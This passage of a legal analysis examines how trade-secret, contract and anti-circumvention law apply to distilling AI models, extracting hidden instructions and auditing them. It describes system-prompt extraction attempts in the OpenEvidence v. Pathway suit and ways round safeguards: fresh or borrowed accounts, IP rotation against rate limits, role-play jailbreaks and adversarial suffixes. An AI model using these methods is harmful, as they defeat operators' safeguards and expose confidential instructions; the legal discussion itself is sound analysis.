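Tishler thinks it is easy to see how a court could extend the 2020 Compulife ruling to distillation, while Sokhansanj considers such a claim very unlikely to succeed. Sokhansanj has the better argument, because a model's ordinary answers aren't secret, even when deception makes the method of getting them improper. Neither discusses the 2024 ruling, which helps owners with proof. Compulife won without showing what share of its database the scrapers had taken, because its lost business showed that they had taken enough to compete. But that ruling doesn't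 bind courts in California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based.

### The suits over hidden instructions

A model's hidden instructions are a more conventional secret than its answers, because the owner wrote them in advance and tries to withhold them. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, over attempts to extract the system's instructions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Florida to get access and then made dozens of attempts. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quoted prompts that opened with a medical question and then asked for the system's "pr0mpt", spelled with a zero. This is a form of jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.

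Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or described any misappropriation. Troutman (2025), a law firm, asked whether a model's instructions can still be a trade secret if the model freely gives them out. Gershenson and Pope (2026) note in *Trade Secrets 2026* that courts usually protect a product's hidden workings much more than its visible features. They compare a successful attack to giving the victim truth serum.

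The comparison to drugging someone is unfair to Pathway. Drugging a person is wrong whatever they reveal, but it is not obviously wrong to type an unexpected question into a box meant for questions. The false claim to be a medical provider gave OpenEvidence a better argument, because OpenEvidence had restricted the service to medical use.

No court decided between these arguments in the Pathway case. Doximity, a competitor that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to bring it again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence settled a similar suit against Veracity Health that autumn (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and its suit against Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity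 settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

A prominent trade-secret case between two American AI companies concerned employees rather than model outputs. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but let xAI revise it. She wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

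By June the case concerned only one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had allegedly revealed in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI how xAI trained its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without letting xAI revise it. According to Beck Reed Riden, she found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was disclosing trade secrets. She also found that even if he was, OpenAI had only received them, and a company acquires a secret only by actively seeking it. Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is also about former employees, but Apple alleges that they downloaded confidential files and asked job candidates to bring in parts.

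Lin's second reason doesn't help a distiller, who asks for every answer it gets. It might help a startup that builds on a freely available model and learns only later that the model's developer distilled it from Claude, because the startup never sought Anthropic's secrets. Once the startup knows about the distillation, it is less safe, because the DTSA also covers people who use a secret when they have reason to know that someone else got it improperly. Tishler asks when such a company has to start checking where a model came from, and no court has answered that question for AI models.

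Trade-secret law could also apply to a distillation case in a more ordinary way, through a departing employee. Tishler imagines an engineer who leaves a laboratory knowing which prompts draw out its model's abilities most efficiently, then uses that knowledge to run a competitor's distillation. The prompting method could be a trade secret even if the model's answers are not.

### What the criminal law adds

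The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime. Section 1831 covers theft intended to benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832 covers theft for commercial gain and carries up to 10 years. Both also punish attempts, so prosecutors would not have to show that an extraction succeeded.

Both sections nevertheless use the DTSA's definition of a trade secret, so prosecutors would face the same argument that anyone can buy a model's answers. They would also have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. To convict a Chinese company under section 1831, they would have to show that it meant to benefit the Chinese government, or an organisation that the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Showing only that the company was Chinese would not be enough.

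The Act and the DTSA apply to foreigners acting abroad if an act furthering the offence takes place in the United States. Sending requests to an American server might be enough, but Tishler told the New York Times that a US court would find it very challenging to deal with conduct largely in other countries. Sokhansanj worries that if the government calls distillation theft to punish foreign companies, private plaintiffs will eventually use the same definition in domestic cases.

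### The rival company and the audit group under each element

The rival company and the university audit group are in the same position on the first three elements, because secrecy, value and reasonable measures depend on the owner's information and not on who queries the model. If the company's 200,000 answers are a secret, so are the group's 200,000. Auditors therefore benefit if courts reject the argument that a large collection of ordinary answers is a trade secret, even when the defendant is a company they have no sympathy for.

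The company and the group differ less on misappropriation than one might expect. The company used misrepresentation if it opened its accounts under false names, and the group did too if it posed as teenagers to find out how the model treats minors. The civil definition of misappropriation has no exception for research and does not require a profit motive. Section 1832, the criminal provision, is narrower because it applies only to people who intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

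A company accused of copying a model through its API could try to present itself as an auditor. Tishler imagines a defendant who says that it used the answers from another company's model to check its own model, not to train it. The owner of the copied model would need evidence from inside the defendant company to disprove this. It might get that evidence by demanding documents in the lawsuit, but it would first have to file a plausible claim.

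The Compulife decision is more favourable to the group on the amount taken, because the scrapers had taken enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business, while the group doesn't threaten anyone's business. The failure rate it publishes is also its own measurement, not something the owner was keeping secret. Publishing the raw data is riskier. Other researchers need the answers to check the audit properly, but if the group posts all 200,000 online, a competitor can train on them and the owner could call the posting a disclosure. The group would be safer sharing the full set only with researchers who agree not to train models on it.

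A court could order an owner that sued in bad faith to pay the group's legal fees, but this offers limited comfort. OpenAI asked for about $1.04 million from xAI under this rule only after winning the case.

### Publishing hidden instructions

Suppose the group gets a health app to reveal its hidden instructions and finds one to play down a drug's side effects. Publishing the instructions would carry more trade-secret risk than anything else in the group's audit. They are more likely to qualify as a trade secret than the app's ordinary answers, and publication would permanently end their secrecy. The group could argue that it learned them through reverse engineering, by questioning a public product. That argument is much stronger if the group used an ordinary account than if it posed as a doctor to get access.

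If the model gave out the instructions unprompted, the group could cite Lin's view that passively receiving a secret is not acquiring it. That argument might not protect publication, because the DTSA separately covers people who disclose a secret they know they got by accident or mistake.

In the US, section 1833(b) gives individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. A member of the group could therefore send the app's instructions to a consumer protection agency if they suspected that the company was illegally deceiving patients.

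Section 1833(b) would not protect someone who published the instructions or reported a fault that was dangerous but legal. Where it does apply, it blocks only trade-secret claims, so the owner could still sue for breach of contract. It also does not excuse unlawful access to the instructions.

### The EU rules

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as US law does. Article 3 makes it lawful to discover one by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a publicly available product. It also allows this for a product that the person lawfully possesses, if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn. An API customer does not possess the model, so they would have to argue that a model is available to the public when anyone can open an account. This is a reasonable argument, but the directive refers to a "product or object", and a court might decide that a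 remote service is neither.

Contracts have more force here than under the Software Directive, which voids terms that take away a customer's right to study a program. According to the preamble to the Trade Secrets Directive, parties may agree to rule out reverse engineering unless another law limits their freedom to do so. Whether such an agreement can stop someone from studying a publicly available product is less clear, because the wording of Article 3 supports either reading. In any case, Article 4 makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by conduct contrary to honest commercial practices, and a court could easily apply that phrase to a rival that used thousands of false accounts. The owner would still have to show that the answers were secret.

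The audit group would be safer in Europe. Under Article 5, courts must reject a trade-secret claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, or revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest. Unlike the US immunity, this can protect publication, and it covers misconduct that isn't illegal. The group would have a strong defence for publishing the instruction about side effects. If it published a harmless app's instructions only to show that it could extract them, it would have to rely on freedom of expression, which courts would weigh against the owner's interest in secrecy.

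## Can terms of service stop a rival from training on a model's answers?

Contract law gives a model's owner an easier claim than trade-secret law does, because a promise can cover information that is neither secret nor copyrighted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make their customers promise not to train competing models on the answers they receive. Most US courts would probably enforce that promise. But it does not bind anyone who never made it, and Anthropic's own terms may let the company collect very little from a customer who breaks it.

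### What the terms forbid

Each company has one set of terms for the general public and another for API customers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, took effect on 1 January 2026. The clauses below come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, which covers businesses and API customers. A revised version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

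Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from 8 October 2025. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Google (2026) last updated its general terms on 30 July 2026. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* still carried an older date, 23 March, in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

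| Terms | Ban on training | Ban on reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Trying to discover source code or underlying components, including models |
| OpenAI, business and API (May 2025) | The same, with exceptions for some classifiers and for OpenAI's own customisation services | The same, plus "model extraction or stealing attacks" |
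| Anthropic, individuals | Developing competing products or services, including by training any AI model | Decompiling or reverse engineering the services |
| Anthropic, business and API | Accessing the services to build a competing product, including to train competing models | Reverse engineering or duplicating the services |
| Google, general | Using AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model | Reverse engineering to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information |
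| Google, Gemini API | Using the services to develop models that compete with them | Reverse engineering, extracting or replicating any component |

The training bans differ in scope. OpenAI restricts how customers use the answers. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the purposes for which customers can use the service, so a company that used Claude to write code for its own chatbot could break them without training anything on Claude's answers. Google's general terms don't mention competition, so their ban also covers models that don't compete with Gemini.

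It is also unclear what counts as competing. Models that write, translate, program and search compete in some way with much ordinary software. California courts can read an unclear term against the side that drafted it. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by stating in its terms that neither side counts as the drafter.

The rules on automated collection depend on how the customer connects. OpenAI forbids individuals to extract output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic forbids consumers to scrape its services or use bots. Someone who runs a script on the chatbot's website therefore breaks the terms, whatever the script's purpose. The same ban could hardly apply to API customers, because an API is meant to be used by programs. OpenAI forbade them only to extract data in ways the service didn't permit. An API customer who breaches the terms therefore usually does so by training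 on the output rather than by collecting it.

Neither the OpenAI services agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms list the training ban among the clauses that continue after the contract ends. A distiller could therefore close its account, train on the answers it had saved and argue that the ban no longer applied. Anthropic has a stronger reply than OpenAI because its ban concerns the customer's purpose in accessing the service, and because its terms also preserve any clause that has to survive "to fulfill its essential purpose".

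### Proving a breach and collecting damages

An owner that sues for breach has to show that the customer accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss. Acceptance is usually the easiest of these to show. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required clear notice and an act that plainly shows agreement, and it refused to enforce terms that a website had put behind an inconspicuous link. An API customer has to open an account before sending a prompt, so the owner has a good opportunity to meet both requirements.

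A company that signs up under a false name is still bound by the terms if its employee clicked "I agree" on its behalf, but the model's owner has to find out which company it was. A company that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, even though the reseller broke them by selling that access.

Breach is harder to prove, because the owner can't see what a customer did with the answers. A rival's model calling itself Claude is some evidence, but it could have picked up the habit from the many chatbot answers on the web. The rival's training records could settle the question, but they would be much easier to get from a company in California than from one in Hangzhou.

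Breaches of other clauses are easier to prove. The OpenAI services agreement required accurate account information and barred access from countries OpenAI doesn't serve, including China. OpenAI could show a breach of either term from its own records. But a false address causes almost no loss, and the original model's owner wants compensation for the competing model.

To recover lost profits, the model's owner would have to show that customers left because of the distillation, and not because the rival was cheaper or had good engineers. The owner usually can't claim the rival's profits instead, because contract damages compensate for the owner's loss and don't take away the rival's gains.

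Anthropic's own commercial terms limit how much it could recover from a rival that broke them. They cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If each answer cost two cents, a customer that took 200,000 of them would owe at most $4,000. The OpenAI services agreement also had a 12-month cap, but the cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could claim lost profits from a customer who broke the restrictions on use.

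A distiller that used fraudulent accounts might not be protected by the cap on damages in Anthropic's terms. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for a mere breach of contract. To recover more than the cap, Anthropic would need to prove fraud or some other wrong separate from the breach.

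An injunction may be more useful than damages. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to private arbitration, but both keep the option of asking a court for an injunction against misuse. A court could order a rival to stop collecting answers, but it is much less certain to make the rival withdraw a finished model when only some of the model's abilities came from those answers.

Arbitration has an advantage over a lawsuit against a Chinese company because an award is easier to enforce in China than an American court judgment. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments, and its courts recognise American ones case by case. But both countries belong to the New York Convention, which requires each to enforce the other's arbitration awards with limited exceptions. If Anthropic won an award in San Francisco, it could therefore ask a Chinese court to enforce it. The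 court could still refuse on public policy grounds, and China's government has already called the distillation accusations groundless.

### People who never agreed

In 2023 a team at Stanford University trained a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The team prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of OpenAI's terms, but it published the examples, so anyone could download them without opening an OpenAI account.

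Someone who never agreed to an AI company's terms probably breaks no contract by training on a file of its model's answers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that terms of service bind only people who deal with the company and do not "run with" the output. Some restrictions on land, by contrast, bind each new owner.

The companies' own terms strengthen the stranger's position. OpenAI tells customers that they own the output and assigns them any rights it has in it. Anthropic does the same, but only for customers who comply with its terms. That condition matters little, because Anthropic probably has no copyright in the output to withhold.

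A rival faces more legal risk if it persuades customers to leak the answers. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), Altera sold programmable chips and software for designing circuits on them. The software produced a file called a bitstream, which customers had promised to use only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic, a competitor, got customers to send it their bitstreams and used them to make substitute chips. Clear Logic had made no promise to Altera, but the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that it had wrongfully induced the customers to break theirs.

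A company that pays a contractor to collect Claude's answers would be in much the same position as Clear Logic, but a company that found the answers on a public website, without encouraging anyone to break the terms of service, would not be. The model's owner would have to prove which of the two happened.

### Does copyright law override the promise?

A distiller that did accept the terms could still argue that federal copyright law preempts the owner's contract claim. The main test, under section 301 of the Copyright Act, is whether the claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. Even if section 301 does not preempt a state-law claim, courts can still find it preempted if it interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve.

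Owners rely most on *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It charged consumers less than businesses, under a consumer licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a consumer copy and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway.

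Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright is a right against everyone, whereas a contract affects only the people who make it, and "strangers may do as they please". Someone who found ProCD's disc in the street would not be bound by the licence. Like ProCD, an AI company has spent a lot of money on something copyright may not protect, and it sells access on conditions. By the same reasoning, someone who downloads a file of the model's answers without having agreed to those conditions would not be bound by them.

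In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite result. It held that copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim, because a promise not to copy lyrics was too similar to copyright itself. Genius runs a website of song lyrics. It transcribed many of them but did not own the songs, and its terms banned commercial copying. To catch copyists, it mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. Google said its lyrics came from a licensed supplier. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

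The appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. The Fifth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits broadly follow the Seventh, the Federal Circuit in *Bowers*, a case about reverse engineering. The Sixth Circuit said in *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001) that a promise to pay survives but a promise merely not to copy does not. The Genius ruling isn't binding precedent even within the Second Circuit, but it shows how that court may approach other website terms.

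OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably sue in California, where the *Altera* ruling is most helpful to them. Clear Logic argued that copyright law preempted Altera's claim, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because the licence controlled how customers used the software's output, which is not a right that copyright gives. A ban on training with a model's answers can be described the same way. A ban on collecting the answers looks more like a ban on copying, so it is more likely to be preempted.

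But a California trial judge took a much broader view of preemption in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected and sold public posts from the social network X. X sued under its terms, which banned scraping, and Judge Alsup dismissed the suit. He held that the claims over copying and selling posts conflicted with copyright law, because X's users owned their posts and X had only a non-exclusive licence. In his view, X was trying to run a "private copyright system" in which it could refuse uses that federal law might allow.

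Like X, AI companies say that users own their content but restrict what others can do with it. However, Bright Data collected posts that X showed to the public, while a distiller requests new answers, which the model's owner produces in return for money and a promise to follow its terms. Alsup's decision is also a trial court ruling, which other judges in California don't have to follow.

EU law has reached nearly the opposite result. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a travel website collected flight prices from Ryanair's site although the site's terms forbade it. The Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, EU database law does not stop its owner from restricting its use by contract. National contract law still applies, but a distiller in Europe could not easily argue that a model's answers are free to use just because nobody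 has copyright in them.

### Can a company restrict what it does not own?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that AI companies' terms are as enforceable as policymakers assume. They think copyright probably doesn't cover a model's outputs or its weights, which could count as purely functional. An AI company may therefore have no copyright to license, and sells little beyond access to the computers that produce the answers. If courts let the company control those answers by contract, it gets something like copyright in material that Congress left free. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

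The argument against enforcing these terms is strongest for models that companies release for download. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so without copyright protection the user may not need permission. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT still needs the company's permission, because the model stays on the company's servers.

The best reply is that an owner suing for breach is enforcing a condition the customer accepted in exchange for the service, not claiming to own the answers. People often make enforceable promises about things nobody owns. An employee can promise not to reveal an unprotected business plan, and a consultant can promise not to use a client's data for anyone else. Customers who dislike the condition can refuse it and train a model on something else.

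This reply is persuasive against a customer who signed up in order to build a rival. It is weaker when all the leading companies impose similar terms, because a promise demanded of every customer works much like a right against everyone, as with the licence in the Bowers case. Still, most federal appeals courts that have ruled on the point would probably enforce such a promise. The lack of copyright hurts owners more when they try to act against people who never agreed to the contract.

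### Is a ban on competing models itself anticompetitive?

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation. A defendant could challenge a ban on competition under antitrust law, the doctrine of intellectual property misuse or other rules of public policy.

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code is an unusually strong limit on noncompete terms. It voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business, and courts have used it to strike down agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a restraint between businesses is void only if it does more harm than good to competition. A company that trained on a rival's answers would have to prove, with evidence about the market, that the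 terms of service do so.

The owner would say that its ban leaves rivals free to build any competing model they like, as long as they don't use its model's answers, and that companies might invest less in new models if rivals could copy them cheaply. The distiller would answer that a newcomer can't simply go to another supplier. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* describes such restrictions as "standard practice across the AI industry". Similar terms are not illegal unless the companies agreed on them, but they reduce a newcomer's options.

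For now the owners have the better case. Several companies sell leading models, so it would be hard to show that any one dominates the market. A newcomer can also learn from models with downloadable weights, some of which have licences that allow distillation. The distiller's case would improve if those models disappeared or if one company became dominant. Anthropic's broader wording is harder to defend than OpenAI's, because it can stop a customer from using Claude as an ordinary tool to build a competing product.

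The misuse doctrine offers a distiller limited help, because it is mainly a defence to copyright claims and a distiller would be defending a contract claim. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company had made customers promise not to develop competing software for 99 years. The Fourth Circuit held that this was misuse and refused to enforce the company's copyright.

### The companies' own training data

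Many people find the bans hypocritical because AI companies trained their own models on books, websites and code that other people wrote, often without permission. Sokhansanj adds that the companies benefited from open-source software and published research, and warns that AI would become more concentrated if the leading companies could learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its site in breach of its user agreement. Anthropic disputes the allegation.

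The companies could fairly reply that using a public web page is different from breaking a promise made to get an account, but many websites have terms against scraping too. A company that wants courts to enforce its own terms strictly will find it harder to argue that a website's terms should not bind it. Google defeated Genius by arguing that copyright law overrode a website's terms, and a rival that trains on the answers of Google's models could now use the same argument against Google.

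Accusing the plaintiff of hypocrisy has limited value in court. California allows an "unclean hands" defence against plaintiffs who have behaved badly themselves, but the misconduct must relate directly to the dispute, and scraping a newspaper's website has little to do with a rival training a model on ChatGPT's answers.

Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk admitted in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman* that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI could use the admission against xAI, but it would still have to show which terms xAI had accepted and what OpenAI had lost. If Musk was also right that distillation is widespread, any company that sues over it risks having to hand over its own training records.

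That risk may help explain why there are no court rulings on these clauses. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that AI companies had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction to enforce their terms. Despite the accusations of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still not publicly known to have sued to enforce their bans on competing models, though an arbitration could have taken place in private. OpenAI's terms state that a delay in enforcing a clause does not waive it, so the lack of suits doesn't make the bans safe to ignore.

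### The rival company, the audit group and its detector

The rival company in the running example is in breach if it accepted the terms of any of the three companies and trained its competing model on the 200,000 answers. A preemption defence would probably fail in most courts. Its best defences are practical, since the model's owner may be unable to prove the training or may recover only a small sum. If the rival had instead found the same answers in a public dataset, it would probably owe the owner nothing under the contract.

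The university audit group does not break the ban on competing models by publishing failure rates, because a failure rate is not a model. Running its script through the API is not a breach either. The group could still break other terms, for instance by posing as teenagers when registering or by trying to extract hidden instructions. The damages would be tiny, but Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken its restrictions. Some terms also restrict safety testing directly.

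If the group posts all 200,000 answers online, another clause also matters, which forbids Anthropic's customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. Publishing data so that other researchers can check an audit is not obviously support for a rival, but it would be if the group knew that a particular company was waiting for the file.

The group's small harm detector is a model, and its position depends on whose answers the group used:

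- OpenAI: the OpenAI services agreement of May 2025 allowed customers to train classifiers on output, even competing ones, if they did not distribute them or sell them to others. The group could use its detector privately. If it released the detector, it would lose this exception and would have to argue that the detector doesn't compete with OpenAI. That is arguable, because OpenAI offers its own tool for flagging harmful text. The group would also need to check that the revised agreement keeps the exception.
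- Anthropic: Anthropic tells customers that they may train classifiers and content categorisation systems that don't compete with its models. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which seems to rule out some of the classifiers it has just allowed. The group is safer if people write the labels, because the detector then learns to predict human judgements about Claude's answers. If Claude writes the labels, they are both outputs and training targets.
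- Google: the Google API terms ban only models that compete with its services, which a small detector arguably does not. If the group collected its answers through the consumer app, Google's general terms would forbid the detector even if nobody outside the group ever used it.

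## Are account checks, rate limits and safety filters protected by anti-circumvention law?

The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that the usual ways around account checks, rate limits and safety filters probably don't violate section 1201 of the US copyright statute, and later court rulings have only partly weakened that conclusion. Congress passed section 1201 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software, which these controls somewhat resemble. The question matters to model owners because they can't sue a rival for breaking terms it never accepted, and may recover little from one that did accept them. Section 1201 could solve both problems, because it binds people who have agreed to nothing and sets minimum damages for each violation.

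### What the statute forbids

The main ban, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(3) defines both halves of that phrase:

- To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.
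- A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

Section 1201(a)(2) separately bans making or supplying a product or service that is designed primarily to circumvent access controls, that has little other commercial purpose, or that its supplier markets for circumvention. Section 1201(b) bans tools that defeat copy controls, which limit what people do with a work they can already access. On a film-streaming site, the password check is an access control, and the code that stops a subscriber from saving the film is a copy control.

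Anyone injured by a violation can seek an injunction and either actual damages or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. The statutory total depends on what a court counts as one act. If each of the rival company's 200,000 queries counted as one act, the company would owe between $40 million and $500 million. If opening a false account counted as the act and the company had opened 20, it would owe between $4,000 and $50,000.

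A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both maximums double for later offences. The criminal provision does not apply to nonprofit educational institutions. In a civil case, such an institution owes no damages if it proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law.

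### Account checks

In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office assessed account checks, rate limits and safety filters when it recommended against an exemption for AI research. Supporters of the exemption had explained that suspended researchers return by opening another account with a different credit card and phone number, or by borrowing a colleague's.

The Office accepted that a login is a typical access control because the user has to supply a password or an API key. Breaking into the login system through a back door could therefore violate section 1201. But most district courts have held that using a valid password without permission does not. The user has supplied what the login requires, so they haven't bypassed it.

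The early case on this point, *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), also involved a competitor. I.M.S. ran a password-protected service that tracked magazine advertising. It accused its rival Berkshire of logging in with a password I.M.S. had issued to somebody else and copying content from the service. The New York judge agreed that the password check was an access control, but dismissed the section 1201 claim because Berkshire had used the password in the ordinary way.

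Section 1201 is about defeating technology, and other laws cover trespass and deception, so the ruling for Berkshire doesn't make its conduct lawful. But in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a federal judge in northern California, where the leading AI companies would probably sue, disagreed and held that unauthorised use of a password can be circumvention.

Under the majority view, section 1201 would not cover the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026, at least if the account holders used keys that Anthropic had issued to them. Those keys would be genuine even if the account holders had lied about who they were.

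### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time. When a customer exceeds it, the server returns an error instead of an answer. The Office found that a rate limit probably isn't an access control, because it requires the customer to stop sending requests for a while rather than to apply any information.

The Office then considered two ways of dealing with the limit. One is exponential backoff, in which a script waits after an error and doubles the wait after each further error, for example from one second to two, four and eight. OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this, and the Office saw it as closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.

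The other is to rotate IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, so that one customer's requests seem to come from many places. The Office was less certain about this and called the evidence thin. It relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The defendants could still reach the site through other providers, and the judge held that the block did not effectively control access.

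That case is a weak basis for a general rule. CouponCabin blocked everyone who used certain providers, including legitimate visitors, whereas a rate limit applies to a particular customer. A customer who rotates IP addresses to evade the limit comes much closer to what the statute calls "avoid" and "bypass" than one who waits for it to reset.

### Safety filters

The Office divided safety filters into three types. The first is a separate program that checks prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. The second is a set of hidden instructions that tell the model what to refuse. The third is alignment training, which changes the model itself to make it less likely to produce harmful text.

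The Office found that none of these effectively controls access. A user doesn't need a password or any other special information to get past a filter, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass. Filters also make mistakes, and the Office cited a 2023 test by Daniel Kang and colleagues in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody had tried to evade them.

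The error rate is the weaker part of this reasoning, because "effectively" describes how a measure is supposed to work, not how well it works. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a case about a program that decrypted DVDs, the judge rejected the defence that the encryption was too weak to qualify for protection. The Office's first point is more convincing, because a filter restricts what the model outputs to a person who is already using it and doesn't control who may use it.

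The Office also doubted that a jailbreak is circumvention. The system processes a malware question hidden inside a role-play as it does any other prompt, and the filter keeps running. The closest example to traditional circumvention was an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random characters that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The Office thought that even a suffix may not disable the model's safety training any more than clever wording does. It took a similar view of fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, because researchers had shown that fine-tuning on harmless examples can accidentally weaken safety training.

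These findings don't bind courts. The Office was assessing researchers' own accounts of what they did, and it said it was not approving of their conduct. But its reasoning about passwords, waiting and wording doesn't depend on a person's motive, so someone distilling a model could rely on it too.

### What copyrighted work is behind the measure?

Section 1201 covers a technical measure only if it protects a copyrighted work. A model's ordinary answers usually have no copyright, so the owner has to argue that the measure protects its software, the model itself or the hidden instructions.

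The Office thought that copyright probably covers at least some of the programs around a model, such as the user interface and the programs that filter prompts or count requests. But it called the record "thin" on which of these programs a rate limit or filter protects and whether researchers ever reach them. Nobody has conclusively decided whether a model can be copyrighted. Even if it can, a customer might reach only an intermediate program that passes prompts to the model and returns its answers. Two groups that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and that opposed the exemption, similarly said that getting past a safety filter gives a user no more access to the underlying work.

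An owner could answer that using a program counts as access, and that customers use the model every time they send a prompt. This argument is plausible for the account check, since a person can't use the model without an account. It doesn't work well for filters, because a user who gets past one is using the same model as a user who doesn't.

A model's hidden instructions are the owner's best candidate for protection under anti-circumvention law, because copyright may cover their wording and a filter that stops the model from repeating them controls access to that text. OpenEvidence sued Pathway partly under section 1201. OpenEvidence gave the general public two questions a week and verified clinicians unlimited use of its strongest model, and it alleged that a Pathway founder had registered with a Florida clinician's identification number. Pathway replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support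 of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the complaint concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot answered only with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence."

If that is true, the filter worked and Pathway never reached the instructions. The identification number is harder to decide, but using it resembles using the borrowed password in the I.M.S. case. OpenEvidence dropped the suit before the court ruled on either point.

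### Does circumvention have to lead to infringement?

Appeals courts disagree about whether section 1201(a) applies when nobody infringes a copyright. Distilling a model usually doesn't infringe one, so the outcome of a case could depend on which appeals court's rule applies.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain's opener contained a copyrighted program that accepted only a changing code, and Skylink's remote bypassed that check. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because homeowners were entitled to use the software in openers they had bought, so the circumvention had no reasonable relationship to infringement. If the law did not require that relationship, the court warned, a manufacturer could add a little copyrighted code to any product, put a trivial lock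 on it and forbid compatible accessories. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* treats such suits over durable goods as a distinct type, which critics consider anticompetitive.

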